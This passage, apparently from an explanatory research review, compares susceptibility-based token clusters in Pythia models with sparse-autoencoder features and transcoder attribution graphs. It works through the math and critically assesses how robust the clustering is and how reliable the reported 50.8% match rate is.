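# Comparing susceptibility-based token clusters with sparse-autoencoder features and transcoder attribution graphs

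## What are token susceptibilities, sparse-autoencoder features and attribution graphs?

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into an output. Researchers have developed several ways to break a language model's computation into parts that a person can name. Mechanistic interpretability works mostly with activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular text. Its tools include sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which re-express activations as a few active "features", and attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to a predicted word. Developmental interpretability uses a branch of Bayesian statistics called singular learning theory to study the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. One of its tools is the susceptibility, which measures how a part of the network would respond if one token in the training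 data counted for slightly more.

Both families of methods produce long lists of recognisable patterns, such as opening brackets in algebra, closing HTML tags or the names of months. It takes experiments to find out whether two such lists describe the same structure in the model, and the design of those experiments depends on what each method measures.

### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or stretches of white space. In the text "Let p(b) = -b - 14", the opening parenthesis is a token and the text before it is its context. Given a context *x*, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *y* is the token that does come next, the per-token loss is

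$$\ell_{xy}(w) = -\log p(y \mid x, w),$$

where *w* stands for the model's weights. A token that the model thought certain has a loss of 0. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of this loss over the data, written *L*(*w*).

Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position and update it layer by layer. This vector is called the residual stream. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes it as a shared workspace, in which each part of a layer takes the vector as input, computes an output and adds it back. The parts are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention head carries information from earlier positions to the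 current one, and its attention pattern sets how much comes from each. An MLP block processes one position at a time through a bank of simple nonlinear units called neurons. A component is one attention head or MLP block, together with its weights. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

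The model therefore predicts each token at the position just before it. It computes the probability of the parenthesis at the position of "p", before the parenthesis is one of its inputs. The position of "p" is the prediction position, and the position of the parenthesis is the target position.

### Per-token susceptibility

In physics, magnetic susceptibility measures how much a material's magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, carried the idea over to neural networks, with the network as the material and a small change in the training data as the field. The change that matters here gives one token *y* in one context *x* slightly more weight. For a component *C*, the per-token susceptibility is

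$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big).$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Here, the covariance is over many weight settings *w* close to the trained weights *w*\*. The first quantity is the observable φ, which is the rise in average loss, *L*(*w*) − *L*(*w*\*), when only the weights of component *C* move and all the others stay at their trained values. The second quantity is the token's own loss minus the average loss. The susceptibility therefore shows whether changes to *C* that raise the average loss raise this token's loss more or less than the average token's.

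"Close to the trained weights" has a precise meaning. Baker and colleagues draw the weight settings from a localised posterior, a probability distribution of the form

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta\, L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

Here *L*ₙ is the average loss on a sample of *n* data points. The first term makes settings with low loss more probable, and the factor *nβ* controls how strongly. The second term pulls the draws towards *w*\*, with strength *γ*. Without that pull, the distribution might spread over many separate regions of low loss. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) note in *Patterning in Practice* that the localised version restricts the analysis to the region that training found.

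Researchers can't directly compute this distribution for a network with millions of weights, so they sample from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. *Patterning* (2026) describes the method as gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on a loss estimated from a small batch of text, pulls them towards *w*\*, and adds the noise. After enough steps, the weights visited approximate samples from the posterior.

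Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, used a variant of this sampler on Pythia-14M, an openly released model with 14 million parameters. They ran four chains of 100 draws each, with 55 steps between draws, *nβ* = 3 and *γ* = 300, and computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context.

How near the draws stay needs to be checked. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that the usual strength of localisation let each weight move by several times its own magnitude, which changed the model's predictions. Localisation strong enough to preserve the predictions produced draws that reflected only the localisation itself. They studied a model about seventy times larger than Pythia-14M and a related quantity, the local learning coefficient, so their result does not prove that the smaller model's draws strayed. Baker and colleagues name the quality of the sampling as the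 main limitation of their method.

#### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, the trained model has an average loss of 3.0 and the sampler yields four settings in which only the weights of one attention head have changed. A and B are two tokens in context.

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.25 |
| Observable (average loss − 3.0) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
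| Loss of token A | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.45 |
| Loss of A − average loss | −2.1 | −1.9 | −1.7 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Loss of token B | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.85 |
| Loss of B − average loss | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

To get the covariance for A, take each draw's distance from the mean in the observable row (−0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15) and in the row for A minus the average (−0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3), multiply them draw by draw, and average the products. The result is 0.025, so the susceptibility of A is −0.025. For B the second set of distances runs the other way, and the susceptibility is +0.025. (The estimator of Baker and colleagues differs in one detail: it takes the mean of the token's relative loss from a separate set of draws in which all the weights move.)

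The same example shows why a covariance measures a response. Giving token A a small extra share *h* of the data changes the average loss from *L* to *L* + *h*(ℓ − *L*), which multiplies the probability of each draw by exp(−*nβh*(ℓ − *L*)). With *nβh* = 0.1, the four draws become about 1.03, 1.01, 0.99 and 0.97 times as probable as before, and the mean of the observable falls from 0.25 to 0.2475. This shift of −0.0025 is 0.1 times the susceptibility. For any token, the shift is approximately *nβh* times the susceptibility when *h* is small enough. Here, the extra weight on token A makes damaging settings of the head less probable, so the data constrain the head more tightly.

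Baker and colleagues read a negative sign as "expression", meaning that the component helps to predict *y* after *x*. They read a positive sign as "suppression", meaning that the component favours some other continuation or lowers the probability of this one. But a positive value can also mean only that the token depends on the head less than most tokens do, because susceptibility is measured relative to the average change in loss. A token whose loss rises in step with the average has a susceptibility of zero, while a token whose loss did not change across the four draws would have a susceptibility of +0.0125. Baker and colleagues subtract the mean over all sampled tokens before their analysis, which leaves the zero point at the average token.

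A token's susceptibility for a single component is not very informative on its own. The token's susceptibility vector lists its susceptibilities for all the components (32 in Pythia-14M). Tokens whose vectors lie close together form a cluster, and Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters with a graph-based algorithm.

There is some evidence that susceptibility vectors carry information about known mechanisms. Baker and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and no MLP blocks. Earlier work had identified an induction circuit in it, a set of heads that continue repeated sequences (after "the cat … the" they raise the probability of "cat"). Baker and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data, to the susceptibilities. The second direction separated the induction circuit's heads from the rest in all four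 training runs they examined, but it explained only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. The first direction explained 95% and 99%, and was nearly uniform across heads. Raw susceptibility vectors therefore mostly reflect a response that all the heads share, and only a small part of them distinguishes mechanisms.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes a model's activations hard to interpret one neuron at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives one suspected reason as superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing.

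An SAE takes an activation vector *a*, for instance the residual stream at one position in one layer, and first computes a much longer vector *z*:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big).$$

It then tries to rebuild the original vector from *z*:

$$\hat{a} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The matrices *W* and the offsets *b* are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *z* is the activation of one feature, and each column of the decoder matrix is that feature's fixed direction in activation space. If only features 3 and 7 are active, with values 2.0 and 0.5, the rebuilt vector is the offset plus 2.0 times direction 3 plus 0.5 times direction 7. Training pushes the rebuilt vector towards the original while keeping most entries of *z* at zero, usually through a penalty on the size of *z* or a cap on the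 number of active entries. Whoever trains the SAE chooses the number of features, called the dictionary size. The Pythia-70M SAEs that Gordon and colleagues used have 32,768 features for activation vectors of 512 numbers.

Because these equations don't specify what a feature means, researchers assign it a meaning by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what those texts have in common.

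An SAE has to reproduce its own input, so its features describe the network's state at one place but don't show how the network got from one state to the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why MLP blocks make this hard to work out. An SAE feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and tracing a path through all of them can produce circuits too large to handle.

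Their remedy was the transcoder. It has nearly the same form as an SAE and a different target. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write it as

$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where *h* is the input of an MLP block, *f* is ReLU or a similar function, and training pushes the result towards *h*′, the block's output. A transcoder feature thus stands for a step of the block's computation: a pattern in the input that triggers it and a direction that it adds to the output. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

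Transcoders only approximate the blocks they imitate. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, and the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original model's on half of a varied set of test prompts. They restricted the set to tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

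### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at its next-token prediction on one prompt. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 14B, an open model, a completed sentence about a biologist, followed by an unfinished one of the same kind, "Someone who handles financial records is". The model continued with "an", the article that fits "accountant", before it had produced that word.

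To build the graph, Hanna and Ameisen first run the model on the prompt and replace every MLP block with its transcoder. They add each transcoder's error back in, so the altered network matches the original exactly on this prompt. They then freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values from that run. This makes the effect of one feature on the input of a later feature linear, so exact contributions are easy to calculate.

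The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings (initial vectors) of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each layer and position, the errors of the transcoders, and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. An edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where *a* is the activation of the source and *w* is here a "virtual weight", the amount by which one unit of that activation raises the input of the target. The effect travels through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an "accountant" feature has activation 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 towards a feature that promotes "a" or "an". The edge then has weight 2. If the other edges into the second feature add up to 1.2 and an error node contributes −0.3, its total input is 2.9. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in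 Vision–Language Models*, state the general rule: the input of every node, before its own nonlinearity, is the sum of its incoming edges.

For the real prompt, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that fed into features promoting the same word. These activated features promoting "a" or "an", which raised the logit of "an". Hanna and Ameisen then tested this account by intervening on such planning features across their set of similar prompts. When the correct article was "an", setting the features to zero lowered its probability, and multiplying them by five raised it on prompts that a model had got wrong. When the correct article was "a", the interventions did almost nothing. The path through the planned word seems to matter when the model has to depart from the more common article, so a graph for an "a" prompt could contain planning features that don't determine which article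 the model predicts.

Error nodes represent the difference between an MLP block's output and the transcoder's, which Yang and colleagues write as MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*) for input *x*. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can show that something the transcoder missed affected the prediction, but not where it came from. A graph explains little if most of the influence on the answer starts at error nodes.

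The graph has a second gap because attention is frozen. Ameisen and colleagues note that it shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it.

Complete graphs are also too big to read, since even a short prompt's graph can have millions of edges. Researchers therefore prune them. Hanna and Ameisen keep the smallest set of nodes that carries 80% of the total influence and the smallest set of edges that carries 98%, then group similar features by hand. The simplified graph still describes a single prompt, whereas a susceptibility cluster may hold hundreds or thousands of tokens from different texts.

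### Weights, activations and positions

A susceptibility summarises how a token's loss changes across hundreds of copies of the network with slightly altered weights. A feature's activation comes from a single run of the trained network with its weights unaltered.

Each change to a component's weights has an equivalent change in activations. Ji and colleagues show that if someone alters the weights of one component, records how its output changes, and inserts that change into the unaltered network, the predictions exactly match those of the network with altered weights. But the equivalent is a change in the component's whole output, potentially at every position in the text, and it need not lie along the direction of any one SAE feature. A susceptibility then compresses many such changes into one signed number. In practice, disturbing weights and disturbing activations can give quite different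 information. Baker and colleagues compared per-token susceptibilities with the change in each token's loss after ablation, which removes a head's output altogether, and found very little correlation.

The three methods also use different units. A susceptibility vector for Pythia-14M has 32 entries, one for each component, and each entry combines everything that the component does for that token. An SAE of the kind described above has tens of thousands of features at a single layer, nearly all of them inactive at any given moment. Attention heads supply entries of the susceptibility vector, but in an attribution graph they appear only as fixed channels inside the edges, not as nodes.

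The mismatch that most affects a comparison is that a susceptibility concerns the prediction of a token, while an SAE feature describes what is present at whichever position a researcher examines. The susceptibility of the parenthesis in "Let p(b)" concerns the prediction of a parenthesis from "Let p", which the model makes at the position of "p". An SAE feature at that position might represent a variable name following "Let", or a prediction that a bracket comes next. At the position of the parenthesis itself, the parenthesis is already part of the input, so a feature that responds to every opening parenthesis will be active there whether or not the model had predicted one. An attribution graph that ends at the logit of the parenthesis explains the same prediction that the susceptibility concerns.

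## How are tokens grouped by susceptibility, and how far can the groups be trusted?

Susceptibility clusters depend on both the model and the procedure used to find them. Gordon and colleagues began with 780,000 susceptibility vectors, linked each token to the tokens with the most similar vectors, and looked for groups of tokens with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. They found 510 clusters, but their choices at each step affected which clusters emerged and which tokens each one included.

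### From susceptibility vectors to a graph

The tokens come from the Pile, the public text collection used to train the Pythia models. Gordon and colleagues sampled 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 subsets, including computer code, patents, court opinions, medical abstracts, emails from the energy company Enron, and `dm_mathematics`, a set of computer-generated school math problems. The subsets have equal weight in the sample, whatever their share of the Pile, which probably helps explain why so many clusters concern algebra problems and email addresses.

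Each token has 32 susceptibilities, one for each model component. The paper describes a component as an attention head, but Pythia-14M has only 24 heads. Adding its six MLP blocks and two embedding matrices (input and output) gives 32, and the same method gives the right number of components for the five larger models the paper covers. The susceptibilities therefore seem to cover the MLP blocks as well as the heads.

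Raw susceptibilities are a poor basis for measuring distance between tokens, because their scales differ across components and they tend to rise and fall together. Gordon and colleagues first rescale each component's values to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all tokens. They then subtract the mean of each token's 32 values from each of those values. With only three components, for example, a token with rescaled values of 2.3, 1.9 and 2.1 and a token with 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1 would both become 0.2, −0.2 and 0, although the first had a much larger response overall.

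The second step discards most of the variation. In Pythia-14M, the first principal component explains 71% of the variance, and the paper treats the subtraction as equivalent to removing that principal component. The two are exactly equivalent only if it weights all 32 model components equally. The remaining variation reflects differences between the model components' responses to each token. A token that gets nearly the same response from every model component ends up near the centre of the space, whatever its context.

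The next step turns the vectors into a graph, with a node for each token and edges to its 45 nearest neighbours. The edge between tokens *i* and *j* has the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}\right),$$

where *v* is a token's processed vector and σ is the distance to its 45th neighbour. If two tokens are each other's 45th neighbour, their edge has a weight of e⁻¹, or about 0.37, whether the region around them is crowded or nearly empty. A thinly populated group can therefore hold together as firmly as a dense one.

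### Finding the clusters

The quality of a candidate group *S* is its conductance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}(S) = \frac{w(S,\bar S)}{\min\big(\mathrm{vol}(S),\,\mathrm{vol}(\bar S)\big)}.$$

The numerator is the total weight of the edges that leave *S*. The volume of a set is the sum of its nodes' degrees, where a node's degree is the total weight of its edges. An edge inside the set counts twice, once from each end. If the edges inside a small group have a total weight of 900 and those leaving it have a total weight of 200, the volume is 2,000 and the conductance is 0.1. A small random set has a conductance near 1, because almost all its neighbours lie outside it.

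Checking every possible group is infeasible, so Gordon and colleagues search outwards from one randomly chosen token, the seed. They use a random walk that follows heavy edges more often than light ones and has a 0.1% chance at each step of jumping back to the seed. The share of time the walk spends at a token is that token's personalised PageRank. Tokens in the seed's group score highly because the walk seldom leaves the group. A fast approximation gives non-zero scores to roughly 10,000 tokens. The procedure sorts these from highest to lowest, computes the conductance of the set of tokens above each possible cutoff, and selects the set with the lowest conductance.

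Most early seeds fall in a large central mass, which the paper calls the main body. The density there is fairly even, so no early stopping point stands out and the best section contains more than 99% of the scored tokens. The procedure then rejects that section and removes all the scored tokens from the list of possible seeds. If the best section has fewer than 20 tokens, the procedure removes only the seed. Any other section becomes a cluster, and its members are also removed from the list. The search stops when fewer than 0.1% of the tokens remain on the list.

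This produced 510 clusters with a mean size of 976 tokens. The sizes add up to 497,760, so the clusters cover at most 64% of the 780,000 tokens. They may cover less, because clusters can overlap. The paper says that each token belongs to exactly one cluster, but the published algorithm removes clustered tokens only from the list of seeds. It leaves them in the graph, where a later search can add them to another cluster.

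At least 36% of the tokens therefore belong to no cluster, even though some of them follow obvious patterns. For example, full stops that end ordinary sentences form a recognisable region in the paper's map of the vectors but have no cluster, while full stops after mathematical expressions have one (C94). The lack of a cluster for a pattern is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't respond to it.

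The 510 clusters also don't all capture distinct patterns. C210 and C331 have the same label, the "d" in legal citations such as "F.2d". C53 and C450 both contain "the" after "that" in legal and technical documents. The paper mentions a conductance threshold as an important setting, but the published algorithm doesn't include one, so it could accept a cluster that is fairly weakly separated from its surroundings.

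### Why similar predictions should lie close together

The theory behind the clusters starts from a table of the data, with a column for every context, a row for every token, and the probability of each token after each context in the cells. Singular value decomposition rewrites this table as a sum of simpler ones, each combining a pattern over contexts, a pattern over next tokens and a singular value that gives its strength. Gordon and colleagues, following earlier work by Chen and Murfet, call each such combination a mode. One mode, for example, might pair contexts that have an unclosed bracket with closing brackets as next tokens.

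To describe one token *y* in one context *x*, take the value of context pattern α at *x* and multiply it by the value of token pattern β at *y*. The result is the propensity *s*<sub>αβ</sub>(*xy*), which depends only on the data. Any token's loss is a sum of contributions from pairs of patterns, weighted by its propensities. Covariance is linear, so the susceptibility vector splits up in the same way:

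$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi.$$

Here χ<sub>αβ</sub> is the model's response to one pair of patterns, and the last term is a constant that makes the average susceptibility zero. If two tokens have almost the same propensities, they have almost the same susceptibilities. In this precise sense, tokens that follow their contexts "for similar reasons" lie close together.

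But two tokens with different propensities can have the same susceptibilities. The paper points out that this can happen when the model doesn't respond to the patterns that distinguish them. It can also happen because the formula compresses an enormous number of propensities into 32 values, and different mixtures can produce the same 32 values. Two tokens in the same cluster may therefore be there for the same reason, but the clustering doesn't prove it.

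#### A full stop followed by a capital or a newline

The paper works through a small example with three equally common contexts, all ending in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first context, a newline always follows the second, and either can follow the third. If both are equally likely after the third, the table of probabilities is:

| Next token | Capital context | Newline context | Ambiguous context |
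|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Newline | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The decomposition yields two modes. The first, with a singular value of 1/√2 (about 0.71), gives equal weight to all three contexts and to both continuations. The second, with a singular value of 1/√3 (about 0.58), contrasts capitals with newlines. In the second mode, the capital context has a positive value and the newline context has a negative one. The ambiguous context has a value of exactly zero, even if it favours one of the continuations.

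Multiplying out the definitions gives the propensities of each possible token in context. (A third context pattern, with a singular value of zero, adds two terms that the table omits.)

| Token in context | Even context, even token | Contrast context, contrast token | Even context, contrast token | Contrast context, even token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word, capital context | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
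| Newline, newline context | 0.71 | 0.87 | −0.71 | −0.87 |
| Capitalised word, ambiguous context | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Newline, ambiguous context | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |

If a model responded only to the first column, all four tokens would share one point. Responses to the other columns pull them apart.

The table also shows a problem with the simplest version of the theory. The paper explains a typical cluster by one dominant mode, through the terms that pair a mode's context pattern with its own token pattern. These terms, in the first two numerical columns, are identical for the capitalised word and the newline in their own contexts. They separate predictable continuations from unpredictable ones. In this example, only the mixed terms, in the last two columns, separate capitals from newlines, which is the distinction the clusters are supposed to reflect.

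In Pythia-14M, the two continuations do fall into separate clusters. C189 consists mostly of newlines after sentence-ending punctuation. The clusters are evidently finer than the contrast in the example, though, because the capitalised words are spread across at least eight of them. C280 contains "However", "Thus" and "Therefore", C305 contains words such as "In", "At" and "Since", and C351 and C365 both contain the word "A" after a full stop in scientific text.

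Gordon and colleagues present the correspondence between clusters and dominant modes as a hypothesis because it can't be checked directly. Computing the modes of real text to compare them with the clusters would require knowing the true probability of every token after every context.

### Splitting and joining tokens by role

If the clusters reflect how the model makes predictions, a token with two roles should appear in different clusters. The asterisk falls into C15 and C57 as a multiplication sign and into C504 as a marker of italic text. But C57 comes from `dm_mathematics` and C504 from scientific and academic writing, so the asterisks might be separate only because the surrounding documents differ.

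The paper's list includes better-controlled cases, where document type can't explain why the same token falls into two clusters. The opening parenthesis has one cluster after function names (C81) and another before multiple-choice options (C241), both from `dm_mathematics`. The dollar sign, which marks the start and end of math in LaTeX, has separate clusters for opening (C49) and closing (C68), both drawn from the same two subsets.

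The opposite test is whether different tokens with the same role fall in the same cluster. C58 contains the letters *h*, *u*, *y*, *o* and *w* where they are variables after a multiplication sign. C63 contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Grouping by token alone couldn't produce either cluster.

Tokens that share a role are not always grouped together, though. The variables *s* and *t* after a multiplication sign have their own cluster, C51, and *z* has C219. The word "will" in grant proposals also has a separate cluster, C411. If role alone decided membership, the variables should share a cluster. Their separation shows that a token's identity still affects its grouping, even in the examples that best illustrate abstraction.

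The clusters look fairly uniform to a human reader. Gordon and colleagues drew 30 tokens from each of twelve clusters and judged whether they fitted a common theme. In seven clusters, including all those they had chosen at random, more than 90% did. The weakest was C455, a cluster of 5,122 tokens labelled "capital letters as part of capitalized words", where only 15 of the 27 clear cases fitted. The theme used for the check can also be broader than the cluster's label. C217 is labelled as the content of HTML closing tags, but its sample also contains reference codes from medical papers, and the theme was tags "or citations".

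### The Gaussian control

Gordon and colleagues tested whether the clusters depend on the loss landscape (how the loss varies with the weights) or would appear under any random disturbance of the weights. They repeated the analysis on the same tokens with *nβ* set to zero, which removes the loss from the sampling distribution and leaves Gaussian noise around the trained weights.

| | Usual sampling | Gaussian noise |
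|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Mean cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Largest possible coverage of tokens | 64% | 21% |
| Mean token entropy | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Variance explained by the first principal component | 71% | 87% |

Token entropy measures the variety of tokens in a cluster and is zero when they are all the same. The paper doesn't state the unit. If it uses natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.23 corresponds to about 3.4 equally common tokens and 0.94 to about 2.6. If it uses bits, they correspond to about 2.3 and 1.9 tokens. The usual clusters are more varied, but the average variety is low in either unit, and many clusters consist mostly of one token.

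Some distinctions between roles disappeared along with the noise. Opening and closing double quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters, and opening HTML tags no longer had a cluster, though closing tags still did. The components' responses also became more similar, which left less information for separating tokens.

These results are good evidence that the sampling distribution shapes the clusters, and they make it unlikely that the search would find the same groups in any set of 32 correlated numbers. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because the control probably changes the severity of the disturbance as well as its shape. Without the loss term, only the pull towards the trained weights keeps the draws away from damaging weight settings, so the Gaussian draws probably harm the model more than the usual draws do. A fairer comparison would shrink the Gaussian noise until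 it raised the average loss as much as the usual draws do.

It is also hard to say that one set of clusters is better than another, because, as Gordon and colleagues concede, no clear measure of cluster quality exists. Larger and more varied clusters could capture more abstract roles, or they could be mixtures.

### Clusters in larger models

Two further experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the first, Gordon and colleagues kept the 510 token groups from Pythia-14M but rebuilt the graph from each larger model's susceptibilities. The groups' conductance stayed well below 1 in every model, while random sets scored about 1.

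The tokens in a typical group therefore stay closer together than random sets of tokens do. This is a weak test, because occurrences of a single token in similar contexts would probably stay together in any competent model. A stricter test would use random sets with the same mixture of tokens as the cluster. All these models were also trained on the Pile. The result fits the paper's interpretation that the clusters reflect patterns in the data to which larger models also respond, but the models need not handle those patterns in the same way.

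In the second experiment, they ran the whole clustering procedure afresh on each model.

| Model | Components | *nβ* | Steps between draws | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 32 | 3 | 55 | 510 |
| Pythia-31M | 56 | 3 | 120 | 358 |
| Pythia-70M | 56 | 3 | 200 | 254 |
| Pythia-160M | 158 | 3 | 140 | 311 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 | 10 | 160 | 241 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 410 | 10 | 160 | 249 |

Every larger model yielded fewer clusters than Pythia-14M, the smallest, even though larger models presumably respond to more patterns. Most of those clusters matched patterns already found in Pythia-14M. The paper suggests this happens because sampling is harder with more weights, distances are noisier with more components, and responses to many more modes blur the groups together. The number of components can't be the whole explanation, since Pythia-31M and Pythia-70M both have 56 components but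 differ by more than 100 clusters. The sampling settings also changed between models, so the counts don't isolate the effect of size.

The third suggestion concerns a limit of clustering itself. If a token's vector mixes responses to many modes, putting the token into one group describes only part of it. Gordon and colleagues propose that larger models may need dictionary learning on the susceptibility vectors, as sparse autoencoders do with activations.

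The drop in Pythia-70M matters for the comparison with sparse autoencoders. The reported match rate of 50.8% comes from comparing the 510 clusters of Pythia-14M with features of Pythia-70M, where the same procedure finds half as many clusters.

### What could move the boundaries

Gordon and colleagues say their results are robust to reasonable changes in the settings, but they give no figures, and several settings seem likely to matter.

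The number of neighbours affects small patterns most. Each token has 45 nearest neighbours, so a token in a group of 20 can have at most 19 of them inside the group. Most of its edges must therefore lead outside the group, however distinctive the pattern is. With fewer neighbours, some small groups might separate cleanly or break into fragments.

The precision of the PageRank approximation limits each search to about 10,000 tokens, so no cluster can be larger than that. The search may reject a very common pattern as main body or split it into pieces. At least eleven clusters concern the word "the", and they differ in the preceding word or the type of text. Some of these divisions may reflect different responses in the model, while others may mark where a search reached its limit. The order of the random seeds could also matter, since each accepted or rejected group changes the list from which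 the next seed is drawn.

Each susceptibility is estimated from 400 draws of the weights. If the draws were independent, an estimated correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 0.05, but successive draws in a chain are not independent. Baker and colleagues call the effect of the sampler's settings "poorly understood" and note that averaging over several chains only partly offsets the dependence between draws. The sampled weights may also drift far from their trained values, as Ji, Wang and Sun found in Pythia-1B.

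A tight cluster doesn't rule out sampling error, because all 780,000 tokens share the same draws. Two tokens whose losses rise and fall together across those draws get nearly the same estimates even when the estimates are wrong, so the error shifts both tokens without separating them. Only a second, independent set of draws would show how far a cluster shifts and whether the same tokens stay in it.

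There is some evidence that susceptibilities measure something real and repeatable. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on grids in which filled cells form a connected path from bottom to top. Susceptibilities indicated that the model would learn this property more easily from sparsely filled grids, and retraining on more of these grids confirmed the prediction. However, their measure tracked the loss on a dataset and did not involve components or clusters.

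In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) drew two-dimensional maps of the susceptibility vectors in four separately trained copies of a 3-million-parameter language model. Broad categories of token, such as word endings, numbers and spaces, tended to occupy the same regions in each map. The mapping method, UMAP, doesn't preserve large-scale distances and tends to make all regions look equally dense, so Wang and colleagues limited their claims to large-scale features. In *Patterning*, the average susceptibilities of broad categories were also generally stable across seven small models. The largest difference was in spacing tokens, to which one model had been deliberately trained to respond differently.

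Averages over a few categories can stay stable while hundreds of narrow clusters gain and lose members. Nobody has yet published a test of whether cluster membership holds across separately trained copies of Pythia-14M, independent sampling runs on one copy, or fresh samples of text. Another useful check would replace the component-level observables with the losses of individual tokens. Elliott and Murfet (2026) explain in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* that this turns the same calculation into a matrix of influences between tokens. Clusters that also appeared in that matrix would depend less on how the researcher divided the model into 32 parts.

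The computation required may explain some of these gaps. The sampling for Pythia-14M occupied 16 high-end GPUs, and individual runs in the project took up to five days. But one could test the search procedure without new sampling by rerunning it on the existing vectors with different seeds and, say, 30 or 60 neighbours, then matching each cluster to its best counterpart in the new list and counting the tokens they share. If *s*, *t* and *z* joined the other variables of C58 in some runs but not in others, the present boundaries between those clusters would reflect the search more than Pythia-14M.

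## What did the first comparison with sparse-autoencoder features find?

Gordon and colleagues found a matching SAE feature for 259 of their 510 clusters (50.8%). They counted a feature as a match if it was unusually active on at least 80% of a sample of the cluster's tokens. They conclude that the two methods recover similar structure. In their full list, however, most clusters built around a single token have a match, while most clusters that join different tokens do not.

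### The SAEs

No pretrained SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used SAEs for the residual stream of Pythia-70M at layers 2, 3 and 4. They chose these layers because middle layers usually have the most interpretable features and using three gives some redundancy. Each layer had 32,768 features, so each cluster had 98,304 candidates.

They credit the SAEs to an earlier project, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether different models learn the same features. Lan and colleagues ran the same text through two models, paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most closely, and measured how well the paired directions lined up. Their main experiments on the Pythia models used SAEs already released by EleutherAI, the research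 group behind Pythia. They also trained their own SAEs on Pythia-70M, with the same number of features.

Gordon and colleagues don't specify which set of SAEs they used, and the choice could matter a great deal. After filtering out poor feature pairs, Lan and colleagues kept only 2 to 4% with their own SAEs, compared with 20 to 30% with the pretrained ones. They attribute the difference to shorter training, since their SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens and EleutherAI's on roughly 8 billion.

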